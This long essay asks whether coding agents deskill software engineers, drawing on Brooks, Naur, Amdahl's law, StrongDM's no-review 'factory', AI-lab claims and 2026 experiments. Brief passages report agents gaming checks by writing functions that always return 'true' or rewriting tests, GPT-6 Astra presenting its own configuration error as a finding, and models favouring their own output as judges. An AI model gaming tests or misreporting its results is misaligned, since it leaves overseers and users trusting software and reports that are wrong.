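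Pressure of this kind matters to the earlier argument about whether directing an agent counts as doing the work, because directing one closely enough to understand the system takes time that somebody has to allow. When Anthropic researchers tested engineers on an unfamiliar library, participants who asked the AI questions generally did better than those who only had it generate code. Scientific American reports that the researchers feared pressure to finish quickly would encourage engineers to just have the AI generate code. Deadlines therefore probably cause some careless delegation, and telling engineers to be more careful won't fix it.

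A faster job isn't necessarily a less skilled one. Willison told Scheiber that reviewing code is never fun and is now most of the job. He also calls reading other people's code a difficult skill, and says it took him about 15 years to get over his dislike of it (Willison, 2025). For *Out of Place in My Own Work*, Russo (2026) interviewed 21 engineers and found that AI tools unsettled their sense of craft, identity and belonging. But people can feel this way because their work has become simpler or because it has become harder in ways they didn't choose, so these feelings alone don't show that the work takes less skill.

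### Who gains from agents

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, applied Braverman's argument to coding agents in early 2026. His example was Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, who had described running five agents at once, checking and redirecting their work. In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Newport argued that managing agents takes much less skill than writing good code from scratch, so a profession that adopted this way of working would have fewer and worse-paid jobs. He added that software would become less stable and that only the technology companies would clearly gain. Newport accepts that AI helps programmers, but he distrusts the claim that handing work to agents is simply the natural next step.

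He gives no evidence for his central premise, and Cherny is an awkward example because he is a senior engineer whose experience presumably helps him see when an agent has gone wrong. One reader replied that engineers with the judgement to run many agents well would be in great demand and earn more. Another asked whether Python programmers are deskilled compared with those who write assembly language, the low-level code that most programmers gave up decades ago. A third answered that programmers still do the thinking when they use a high-level language such as Python, whereas an agent can take that over too.

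Newport and his critics may be describing different people. Srinivasa Desikan argues that engineers' place in the hierarchy determines how AI affects their work, and that the best-known accounts come from people near the top or from companies selling the tools. Simon Willison, who can run four agents in parallel, chooses his own projects and hours, a freedom that the junior engineer who called himself a "proxy to Claude Code" lacks. Srinivasa Desikan draws on more than four million Hacker News and Reddit posts and comments, and on conversations with former colleagues. He acknowledges that Hacker News leans towards founders and senior people, which makes it a poor source on the engineers he worries about most.

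Being near the top doesn't guarantee an easier life. Willison reports being worn out by about eleven in the morning. In *The AI Vampire* (2026), the programmer Steve Yegge attributes this kind of exhaustion to being left with only the difficult decisions. If a tool lets an engineer finish eight hours' work in two, the employer can let the engineer go home or expect four times as much. Yegge worries that companies will choose the second and burn people out. *Pure Signal* (2026) gives his realistic limit as about four hours of work with agents a day.

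Yegge's complaint is almost the opposite of Braverman's. Taylor's machinists lost the decisions and kept the physical work, whereas Yegge's engineers hand over the execution and keep so many decisions that they can't rest. The junior engineer has neither kind of work, and carries messages between a manager who decides what to build and an agent that builds it.

Srinivasa Desikan also worries about offshore engineers in cities such as Bangalore, whose jobs grew out of demand for cheap code. The damage so far looks limited. The Economist's *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that AI was making life harder for many graduates but had not yet destroyed the industry, which employs around six million people.

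### What a tool that writes code changes

The failed forecasts of the 1970s show that employers can want cheaper, more controllable programmers for decades without getting them. They also support Dijkstra's point that mechanising the routine parts of a job can leave a harder job, especially when people keep finding new uses for software. Inferring deskilling today from executives' desire to save money repeats Kraft's mistake.

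Earlier attempts to deskill programming are a much weaker guide to what a coding agent will do. Structured programming, modules and chief programmer teams reorganised work that people still did. However managers divided it, somebody who understood the system had to settle the questions that came up in writing the code. An agent settles many of those questions itself, sometimes badly. It can therefore take over the eight cheap hours without anyone having to find a cheaper person who can do them alone, which employers failed to do in the earlier attempts.

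Dijkstra's reply to Kraft also relied on experienced programmers being scarce, since managers would not discard people they could not replace. The junior engineer at the San Francisco company was grieving the loss of that protection. Dijkstra's other argument, about the non-routine work that remains, still has force, because agents do worse on messy tasks than on well-specified ones. But it protects engineers only while enough of that work is left for people, and agents are quickly becoming able to do more of it.

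The evidence so far doesn't fit the pattern of Babbage's pin factory. If companies were using agents to replace expensive engineers with cheap operators, the cheapest staff should be the heaviest users, but JetBrains found that senior developers were more likely than juniors to leave most of their code to agents. Babbage's arithmetic may now favour pairing a senior engineer with an agent. An employer who can do that has little reason to pay somebody £30 an hour to pass messages between the two, so the simplified jobs Braverman expected workers to end up in may not exist.

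## The case that the work was always understanding

The senior engineers who leave most of their code to agents may be giving up the least important part of the job. People who take this view usually agree with Naur that the main product of programming is knowledge in people's heads, but they disagree with the critics about how engineers get it. They think it comes from working out what a system should do and how its parts should fit together, and that typing the code mostly records the result.

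David Abram said in March 2026 that in his years as a developer, typing had never been the hardest part. He had struggled most with understanding systems, tracking down baffling faults, designing systems that would hold up under heavy load, and making decisions that would save months of trouble later. He thought language models could do none of this, because somebody still has to choose what should exist and why.

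### Essence and accident

The argument is much older than coding agents. People who make it usually cite Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which belong to the nature of software, and accidental ones, which come from how people currently produce it. He took the terms from Aristotle, and "accidental" here means incidental rather than unlucky.

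The essence of a program is a set of interlocking concepts: its data, the relationships among the data, and the operations on them. These stay the same whatever language the programmer uses. At the online shop, the rule that returning the goods cancels the remaining instalments is part of the essence, while the punctuation needed to express that rule in a particular language is accidental.

Brooks gave four reasons why the essence is hard:

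- Programs are complex, because no two parts are alike and the parts affect one another.
- They have to conform to arbitrary outside rules, such as consumer credit law and the payment company's interface.
- People keep asking for changes to any program they find useful.
- Software has no shape in space, so no single drawing can show an engineer the whole of it.

Brooks then argued that the greatest past advances in programming had each removed accidental difficulty. Most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, because programmers no longer had to think about the machine's registers and bits. But no language could settle how the shop should handle returned goods. Brooks concluded that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, because that would require accidental work to take up more than nine-tenths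 of their effort, and he doubted that it did. He considered artificial intelligence and rejected it, because the hard thing was "deciding what to say, not saying it".

When Brooks wrote about AI, he meant speech recognition and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human experts. He underestimated how much AI would contribute to programming, but his distinction doesn't depend on that forecast. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) applies the distinction to current tools, which generate code, tests and documentation quickly but leave people to understand the problem, settle the requirements, choose the architecture and validate the result. The paper restates Brooks's argument without testing it.

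### What a vague request leaves open

Brooks thought the hardest single part of building software was deciding precisely what to build. Fang-Pen Lin, who has programmed for more than two decades, explains in *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026) why this part remains when a model writes the code.

If someone asks a model to build a login page, it will produce a likely one, because it has seen many. Each further request rules out some possible pages but leaves others open. A blue button could be any of many shades, and a second security check could use a text message, a fingerprint or a hardware key. The person might also choose to replace the password with an emailed code. Lin borrows a principle from information theory that describing something takes at least as much information as telling it apart from the alternatives. Whatever a request leaves out has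 to come from somewhere else, such as tests, existing code, a person's decision or the model's guess at what is usual.

A guess is often good enough, as Lin accepts for software with few users and little at stake. A short request can also rely on decisions other people have already made, as when somebody asks for a checkout like Stripe's. But as a system gains users, its owners have to care about security, speed, the law and old features that customers still use. The usual choice on these points may be wrong for a particular business, and only someone who knows the business can tell.

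Lin's examples of agents' most impressive work fit this account. A team of Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler that could translate the core of the Linux operating system, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used AI to rebuild the web framework Next.js in a week. Both projects could use large collections of tests that other people had written, so most of the work had already been specified. Anthropic's compiler still produced slower programs than established compilers did, and Lin says this is because the tests did not specify speed.

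The principle shows that the missing information must come from somewhere, but not that a person must supply it. An agent might read the company's records or ask the sales department itself. That would take more than writing code, though, so Lin's argument still supports the claim that understanding was a separate and harder job.

Brooks also gave a reason to expect agents to help with that job. He thought clients could not specify a modern system completely until they had tried some versions of it, so he recommended building rough prototypes quickly. An agent can build a crude instalments page for the sales department to try the same day, and their complaints will reveal requirements nobody had thought of. This gives some support to the idea that engineers will have more room for understanding, but it also means a tool for writing code can ease an essential difficulty.

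### Checking against one's own model

In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke defends this way of working on Naur's terms, but admits that even a conscientious engineer who uses agents will have a less detailed mental model of a program than one who writes every line. He doesn't think this is a disaster, because every mental model leaves something out. Before AI tools, engineers who knew every line of their own code often knew little about the libraries it used, the operating system or the instructions the processor ran.

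Goedecke runs two or three agents at once on a question or a piece of code. He scans each result and quickly judges whether it fits his model of the system. About 80% of the time it doesn't, so he stops the agent or tells it what it overlooked. He reviews the other 20% carefully, exploring the codebase and testing by hand. About half of those results, or 10% of the total, become proposed changes.

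He argues that this shows the theory is still his own, since otherwise he would accept most of the output. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an engineer who directs agents can't have a theory of the program. But it doesn't show where his theory came from, and like Naur's group A, he may be relying on understanding he built by hand. The rejection rate is also informative only while agents are often wrong. If they improve until an engineer accepts 80% of their work, the engineer might have a good theory or none at all.

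In *Coding Is Dead, Long Live Programming*, Cooper describes one such exchange. He was working on Brighter, a messaging framework that users often configure wrongly, and asked an agent to design a tool to catch their mistakes. The first design overlooked some of the levels at which users can configure Brighter. When Cooper explained these, the agent proposed a model of Brighter's message pipelines but did not use the existing code that builds them. After a second explanation, it proposed extending that code. Cooper then noticed that the project already contained a better way to express the tool's rules.

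The agent overlooked what the code could already do, as Naur's group B had, and Cooper corrected it as group A had. He considers this conversation programming, because he was working out how the new feature fitted his theory of Brighter.

Even so, models can probably do some of the things Abram says they can't. Goedecke often races agents to find the cause of a fault, and sometimes the agents win.

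### How much time writing code takes

If writing code was a small part of the work, automating it should speed up the whole job only a little. Computer designers call this rule Amdahl's law. With a term added for extra checking, it is

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s + c)

where f is the share of the original time that went on writing code, s is how many times faster the writing becomes, and c is the additional checking as a share of the original time.

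Suppose a change takes ten hours, three of them spent writing code. If an agent writes the code instantly, seven hours remain, and the speed-up is 10/7, or 1.43. If checking the agent's code then takes an extra hour and a half, the total is 8.5 hours and the speed-up is 1.18. If the extra checking takes three hours, as long as the writing did, there is no speed-up.

The 30% in this example is an assumption, and estimates of the true share differ. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024 about their previous working week. Coding took about 11% of it, meetings and other communication 12%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and code review 5%. Only 8% of invited developers replied, and a security drive at Microsoft at the time may have left less time for coding.

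*Today was a Good Day*, an earlier and much larger Microsoft study by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, collected 5,971 responses about how developers spent their days. Tom Zimmermann, one of its authors, said on a Microsoft Research podcast (2019) that developers wrote code for 96 minutes on a good day and 66 on a bad one, or 20% and 14% of an eight-hour day.

*Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020) gives a very different figure for another company. Developers there reported 5.4 hours of programming a day, 1.6 hours of testing and about two hours of meetings, so programming took up about 60% of those nine hours. Much of the gap probably comes from how programming was defined, since Kumar and colleagues asked separately about debugging, refactoring and writing tests, which other developers might call programming.

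| Share of time spent writing code | Speed-up if writing takes no time | Speed-up if checking also grows by 15% of the original time |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (Kumar and colleagues) | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| 20% (a good day at Microsoft) | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 30% (the example above) | 1.43 | 1.18 |
| 60% (developers at the other company) | 2.50 | 1.82 |
| 90% (Brooks's condition) | 10.00 | 4.00 |

With the lowest share, the extra checking would make the whole job slower.

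The 15% is also an assumption. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), reviewing was the only task on which developers felt they spent more time with an assistant. Even there, the average rating was barely above "about the same" (3.03 and later 3.15, where 3 meant no change). In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. But 83% said agents reduced their workload, so checking probably hasn't cancelled the gain for most of them.

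Experience at Microsoft fits the general pattern. In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026) report that even a tenfold improvement in coding productivity brought only modest gains across the whole process. They responded by automating more of the process, including the choice of what to improve, and report three times the engineering efficiency of coding agents alone. Their method works on tasks whose goal a computer can measure, such as how fast a database answers, and even there they call review a mostly open problem.

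*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the same law to chip design, points out another limit of this arithmetic. If agents also speed up specification, debugging or verification, they accelerate a larger share of the work than the time spent writing code. The stages also don't have to happen one after another, as Goedecke's parallel agents show.

The programmer Dan Luu objects to the whole idea of such a ceiling in *Against essential and accidental complexity*. Luu argues that to know how much difficulty is accidental, Brooks would have had to imagine the projects that people in 1986 didn't attempt because their tools made them hopeless. Brooks also thought the big gains from programming languages were over, shortly before languages arrived that made many tasks far quicker. As an example of how tools can limit work, Luu cites the team of 5,000 that built Windows 2000, which could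 merge at most about 100 changes a day because of its version control, the software that combines everyone's work. Luu estimates that essential complexity made up no more than 1% of one recent task, querying a company's performance data.

Luu's tasks started from a fairly clear question and the shop's instalments did not, so the essential share must vary greatly between jobs. The point about projects nobody attempts is harder to answer. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), engineers said they used agents largely for work outside their usual tasks, including jobs they would otherwise have put off. A formula that compares how long the same job takes before and after adopting agents misses this work.

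*Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) cites a field study in which professionals spent 58% of their time understanding programs, and *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) puts earlier estimates at 52–70%. These figures support the claim that understanding was most of the work, but they are less reassuring for this position than they look, because developers did much of that reading so that they could change the code. If an agent reads and changes the code, the engineer can skip understanding it too, which would count as a bigger speed-up in the formula.

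### The comparison with compilers

Defenders of agents often compare them to compilers, as one of Newport's readers did. Hardly anyone reads the assembly language a compiler produces, and few people think this made programmers less skilled. On this view, code in today's languages is becoming another layer that engineers can ignore.

Carson Gross, who created the web library htmx, calls this a category error. A compiler is deterministic, so the same source code always gives the same result, whereas an agent may answer the same request with two different programs. Programmers also keep their source code and compile it again after each change, but they usually don't keep the prompts they gave an agent. A compiler produces only machine code, while an agent may produce any kind of software.

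Lin's argument points to a difference more basic than determinism. Source code settles what the compiled program must do, while a request in English leaves much of that open. An agent that always gave the same answer could therefore still lose a penny every time the shop split £100 three ways.

Teams lose the source partly out of habit. They could keep a detailed specification and its tests, and have agents regenerate the code from them. Lin doubts that this would save much on a serious system, because English is too imprecise for the details and a specification containing all of them might be as long as the code. Brooks quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who similarly said that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language. If so, engineers who write such specifications are still programming.

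The comparison supports a narrower claim, the one Goedecke makes. Engineers can safely ignore a layer if it is reliable and something they understand determines what it must do. Agents' code doesn't yet meet either condition in general. Gross therefore holds that developers still need to understand generated code, certainly in critical systems, and recommends using agents for small changes that a person can follow. Gross makes an exception for mechanical reorganisation, which adds no behaviour. The engineers Gross has in mind take pride in removing code or keeping it out of a system, which takes a different skill from producing it.

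### Was coding ever the hard part?

Many people sum up this position with the slogan that code was never the hard part. Gross has some sympathy with the sentiment but replies that coding was at least part of the problem.

*“Code was never the hard part” is an insult to all programmers* asks why, if coding was easy, companies paid programmers so much and tested them with algorithm puzzles, and why software has so many bugs. It argues that if deciding what to build was harder, product managers should have faced tougher interviews and earned more than developers. In *Writing code was hard, actually*, Promptless points out that companies competed for software engineers for thirty years, and asks why nobody was calling coding a trivial formality in 2018. The idea that writing code isn't the hard part wasn't invented to excuse AI, since Brooks had been saying it since 1986 and Dijkstra's reply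 to Kraft is older still. But neither called coding trivial, and Promptless is right that a skill can become less scarce without ever having been easy.

High pay shows that few people could do the job, but not which part of it was hard. Until recently, companies had to pay for understanding and coding together, because someone who understood a system couldn't change it without writing code. The comparison with product managers is better evidence, but it still misses much of what Brooks meant, since a product manager may ask for payment by instalments and leave the engineers to discover the problem of returned goods.

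The two sides also mean different things by "coding". Cooper recalls that large organisations once employed programmers, who decided on a program's algorithms and data structures, and coders, who turned those decisions into statements for the machine. High-level languages let one person do both jobs. The slogan is roughly true if coding means the coder's job, but false if it means everything programmers did at the keyboard, because that included a good deal of design, which their salaries also paid for.

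Even the old division of labour between specification and coding was never clean. Cooper quotes Herbert Bennington on how teams produced large programs in the 1950s. Coding was ideally a mechanical translation of the specification, but Bennington found that "detailed coding uncovers inconsistencies", which sent people back to revise the specification. This supports the critics' point that writing code forces decisions nobody planned, which is a more serious objection to the slogan than the one about pay.

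Cooper's answer is to do more of the design beforehand and watch the agent as it works. Agents also make it easier to change a design later. Programmers who had written everything by hand often resisted a better design because of the rework, but an agent can redo the code, as long as there are tests to show that the program still behaves as before.

But the thinking still takes time. Suppose one of the three hours spent writing code in the ten-hour job went on design problems that came up along the way. An engineer who lets an agent write the code but still works through those problems needs eight hours, a speed-up of 1.25 before any extra checking. An engineer who skips them finishes in seven hours, but without anyone having decided what happens to the penny.

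## The case that AI will take over the understanding too

The agent's code has to do something with the penny, and the agent may even have chosen correctly and be able to explain its choice. Critics and defenders of coding agents both treat this as second best because they assume that a person must hold the theory of the program. A third group thinks agents will come to hold that theory. Engineers could then lose their understanding of a program without harming it, and agents would take over the skills that defenders expect engineers to move into, as well as writing code.

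Few people argue for this position as carefully as Naur's followers argue for theirs. It appears more in how a few companies already work and in what people at AI laboratories say about their models.

### Shipping code that nobody reads

In July 2025 StrongDM, a company that makes security infrastructure, set up a small team to find out how far it could get without writing any code by hand. Justin McCarthy, the chief technology officer, described the result in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). People at the "factory" are not allowed to write or review code. For anything they do themselves, engineers should ask why a model isn't doing it. McCarthy also thinks a team should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, which over 250 working days is $250,000, more than most engineers earn.

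McCarthy traces the idea to October 2024, when Anthropic released a new version of its Claude 3.5 model. Before that, he says, an agent that worked on a program for a long time piled up mistakes until the program collapsed, but afterwards correctness began to compound. Even if each change has only a 1% chance of adding a fault that nobody repairs, a program has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 changes without one. A program can improve over many changes only if agents repair faults at least as fast as they add them.

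Ordinary tests did not achieve this because the agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true" to pass a narrow test. An agent can also rewrite a test stored in the codebase. So the team wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. It replaced pass and fail with "satisfaction", the fraction of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user, and often used a language model to judge this. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, it built working copies of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs.

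In one scenario for the online shop, a customer might buy a coffee machine in instalments and return it after the first month. If the program charges the customer again, the run fails, however good the code looks. But the scenario exists only if somebody thought of returned goods. McCarthy's factory starts from specifications and scenarios, so it mainly automates writing and reviewing code, and leaves people with much of what Brooks considered the hard part. This may already be changing, since the team has a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models propose some of them and people choose.

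McCarthy gives no figures for faults, and the team was less than seven months old when he wrote. His account is good evidence that a company will work this way, but only weak evidence that the software lasts.

Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration of StrongDM's method, calls it the Dark Factory. The name comes from the highest level in Dan Shapiro's ranking of ways to program with AI, and refers to factories that leave the lights off because robots don't need to see. In *The Software Dark Factory*, Mechanical Orchard, a company that modernises old systems, defends StrongDM's two rules on the condition that the customer knows "what you want, and how you'll prove you got it". Replacing an old system suits this approach because the customer can get much of both answers from the old system's behaviour, whereas the shop's instalments had no earlier version to copy.

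The sharpest objection so far is legal. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes a team building security infrastructure that treats human review as an obstacle instead of a safeguard. It argues that this inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that regulators are not prepared for the change. A court could presumably still hold the company liable whether or not anyone had read the code. The harder problem is that after a failure, nobody at the company could explain what the program was supposed to do, though an agent might.

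### What people at the AI laboratories say

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, writers at the newsletter Latent Space had tried it on every practical task they could think of. They concluded that it belonged to a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". They reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said artificial general intelligence had arrived, and that his colleague Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. Pachocki's claim was much weaker, because interns work under supervision.

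People at Google are divided on this question. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* that coding already feels like narrow superintelligence, but he thinks AI speeds up human ambition rather than replacing it. In AI Engineer's *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* (2026), the DeepMind researcher Benoit Schillings says that generating code has become comparatively easy, while software architecture, understanding large codebases and planning remain difficult.

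Schillings's point there is similar to Brooks's, but Brooks thought the hard part was inherent in software, while Schillings treats it as a research problem that his laboratory is working on. He proposes that models could get better at coding through reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a system improves by practising against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at chess.

All of these people work for companies that sell the models or had early access to them, which is a reason to discount their optimism somewhat. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had less incentive to be optimistic. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) recall in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Ho tried to hand his own work to AI, which failed every task. He still forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

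### Can an agent have the theory of a program?

If an agent can explain a program, justify its parts and change it sensibly, it seems to have what Naur asked for.

Goedecke gives two reasons for thinking that agents build theories. The first is that they make changes that work, which is hard to do without understanding the program. He admits that this is not conclusive, since an agent might be matching the program to similar ones in its training data, or forming a local theory that is good enough for one change but causes trouble when many such changes accumulate. His better reason is that people can watch it happen in an agent's logs, which record it guessing how a system works, trying to confirm the guess and revising it. An agent looking into the shop's second charge might reason from symptom to cause as an engineer would, first guessing that the nightly program ran twice, then finding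 that it ran once, searching for other code that ought to touch the payment schedule, and reaching the refund code.

Goedecke has some sympathy with the metaphysical view that only minds can have theories. But if he can see a model testing hypotheses and answering questions correctly, he doesn't mind whether its theory is "real" or a synthetic equivalent. This seems right for someone who has to keep a program running.

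Naur would have doubted that AI could take over this understanding, because nobody can write down the criteria for seeing how a new demand resembles what a program already does. In 1985 this was a strong objection, since a programmer had to formulate criteria before a computer could apply them. Today's models learn from data to recognise faces and tunes, two of Naur's own examples, without anyone writing down the criteria. His argument therefore doesn't rule out that a model could recognise the right kind of similarity between programs, though this doesn't show that any model does.

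Of Naur's three abilities, justification is probably the hardest for agents. An agent asked why each order at the shop has a payment schedule can see from the code what the schedule does. But the reason for it, which is how the accounts department counts sales, may have come up only in a meeting. The agent will probably offer a plausible reason anyway, and a wrong reason can do more damage than none, because the next engineer may act on it.

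Cooper bases much of his case against agents on this gap. He thinks agents can do research and write code but can't act as analyst, designer or programmer, because they lack context that isn't in the code or its documents, and because large programs are too big for a model to process at once. He allows that this may one day change.

Agents lack this context partly because they lack access to it. A new employee who had never spoken to anyone in accounts would not know the reason for the schedule either. Agents can now work well beyond the codebase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model updating customer records, filling in online forms, and installing, testing and troubleshooting software on screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that can use the accounts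 department's software could find out how the department counts sales. But it might not check, and in Cooper's own example the agent missed things that were already in the code.

Goedecke leaves the question open for unusual software. In his experience, agents do well on common kinds of programs, which their training data covers thoroughly, but he can believe that they struggle with very unusual ones.

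### Starting again at every session

The strongest reply is that agents can build a theory of a program but can't keep it. An engineer who spends a year on the shop's checkout knows it better at the end. An agent begins each session knowing nothing about it, which is why Cooper calls agents "continuously new developers". He expects that they will treat each request as new, and that a program they maintain will therefore accumulate several incompatible theories. Naur's compiler decayed in much the same way. Goedecke thinks it is something of a miracle that agents do as well as they do.

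Goedecke hoped for one of two remedies. Models might change their own weights, the numbers they learn in training, as they work on a codebase. Or they might accept inputs long enough for weeks of changes to happen in a single run. Runs have lengthened, and the best public models can now complete tasks that take skilled people days. But in the practice Cooper describes, engineers have agents use files as memory and deliberately start fresh agents rather than continue one long run, because a model's work gets worse as a long session fills up. A fresh agent can read what its predecessor wrote in the files, but anything else the predecessor had worked out is lost.

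By Naur's standards these files are documentation, which he thought could not carry a theory. But agents can write down far more than people bother to, including the designs they rejected and why, and the next agent can read all of it every time, whereas group B overlooked much of the documentation it received. Notes still go out of date. If the accounts department changes how it counts sales and nobody tells the agents, every later session will begin with a false reason for the payment schedule.

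Agents also rebuild a theory in minutes, by Goedecke's estimate, whereas Naur expected a new team's attempt to be slow and expensive. Forgetting matters less when relearning is quick. People forget too, as Willison found with his own applications, and they change jobs. But the rebuilt theory also has to be good, and much the same each time. Researchers could test this by giving ten fresh agents the same program and notes, and asking each to justify the program's design and plan the same unforeseen change. If the ten plans rest on incompatible ideas of the program, Cooper's worry about decay is sound. If the agents agree with one another and with the people who designed the program, the notes can substitute for most of what human memory provides.

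### Flaws and proofs

Recent discoveries have made it hard to argue that AI only rearranges what people already understand. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes in October 2026 for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after auditing the code with OpenAI's and Google's models. Anyone can read PHP's code, and attackers have good reason to study it. To find a flaw there, an auditor has to see that the code permits something its developers never intended, which requires some idea of what they did intend.

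Audits are also well suited to AI. An auditor can often confirm a flaw by making an attack work, so wrong guesses do little harm. In this case, people ran the audits. Repairing a flaw differs because the repair must not break anything else. Linford (2026), in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, reports that an AI system from the company Calif found a critical 12-year-old flaw in Java. He also reports, at second hand, that bank executives and the National Security Agency told Congress that rushed fixes for such flaws had caused outages. If so, flaws are being found faster than they can be safely fixed, and fixing them safely depends more on knowing the whole system than finding them does.

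The spanning tree result is more striking. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. For decades, computer scientists had wanted to know whether a method without random choices could always find one in time proportional to the size of the network. The best known method missed this by a factor that grows so slowly that it hardly matters in practice, but nobody could remove it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose wife had spent about two years on the problem, reports the solution in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted it on 23 November 2026. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they had verified the work, then simplified and clarified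 it.

This reverses the division of labour that defenders of agents describe, in which people supply the ideas and the machine works out the details. The reversal is recent. In September 2025, Aaronson thought AI could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Still, somebody had stated the spanning tree problem exactly long before any model worked on it. The result is strong evidence that AI can do difficult reasoning about design, but it gives little evidence of whether AI would notice that the sales department's request leaves out returned goods.

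It is also unclear how much people need to understand such results. In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day, some with computer-checked proofs. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. Mathematics can manage this way for a while, because a computer-checked proof stays correct and nobody will ask for a change to it next month. The shop will ask for changes to its checkout, so somebody or something will still have to understand it then, even if it is correct today.

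### Everyday work

Figures from inside companies give less support to the idea that people can step away from the work. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About one change in eight needed neither.

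The 88% figure is a single measurement at one laboratory, so it can't show a trend. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share has risen from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing what the AI produces. The share of code that AI writes can therefore triple while people remain involved in most changes. Defenders of agents would expect roughly this, but an early stage of full automation would look the same, and telling the two apart would require measuring the 88% figure again.

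The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, including web applications. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. AI still falls short on about five projects in six, but the best score rose more than sixfold in eight months, from 2.5% to 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

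In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the result as "not yet". The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, since a person would have to find and fix every mistake. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that takes judgement.

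One of the mistakes was a failure of understanding in almost exactly Naur's sense. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. The code ran as written, but Astra had lost track of what the numbers stood for.

In November Epoch ran another round, which Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one, analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If Epoch marked both rounds the same way, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month, while OpenAI's newer model did no better than its predecessor.

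"None on any task" also sounds worse for AI than it is, because Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them. The result can therefore stay at zero until no tasks are left. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

In the November round, models also showed a weakness that such a test does not exaggerate. On research tasks, they preferred their own output to better work by people. A factory like StrongDM's relies on a model to judge whether users would be satisfied with software built by other models. If that judge has the same preference, the factory could report high satisfaction for software that a good engineer would reject.

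## Experiments on whether people understand code an AI wrote for them

As long as models' evaluations of their own work are too lenient, somebody has to understand the code that agents write, usually the engineer who asked for it. Critics and defenders of agents disagree about whether that engineer can understand the code without having written it. Several experiments from 2026 address this question, though each tests only part of it.

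### Learning a library with and without an assistant

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). It used Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once, such as sending a request to one server while waiting for another to reply. Trio is not widely known, and using it requires concepts that Python programmers don't necessarily know.

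Anthropic describes the 52 participants as "mostly junior", but all of them had used Python at least weekly for over a year, and more than half reported seven or more years of coding experience. They were all new to Trio.

After a warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half of the participants had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the library's concepts.

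The gap between the averages, 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, is 17 percentage points, though the paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15. To compare the gap with the ordinary spread of scores, Shen and Tamkin used Cohen's d:

d = (average without AI − average with AI) / standard deviation of the scores = 0.738

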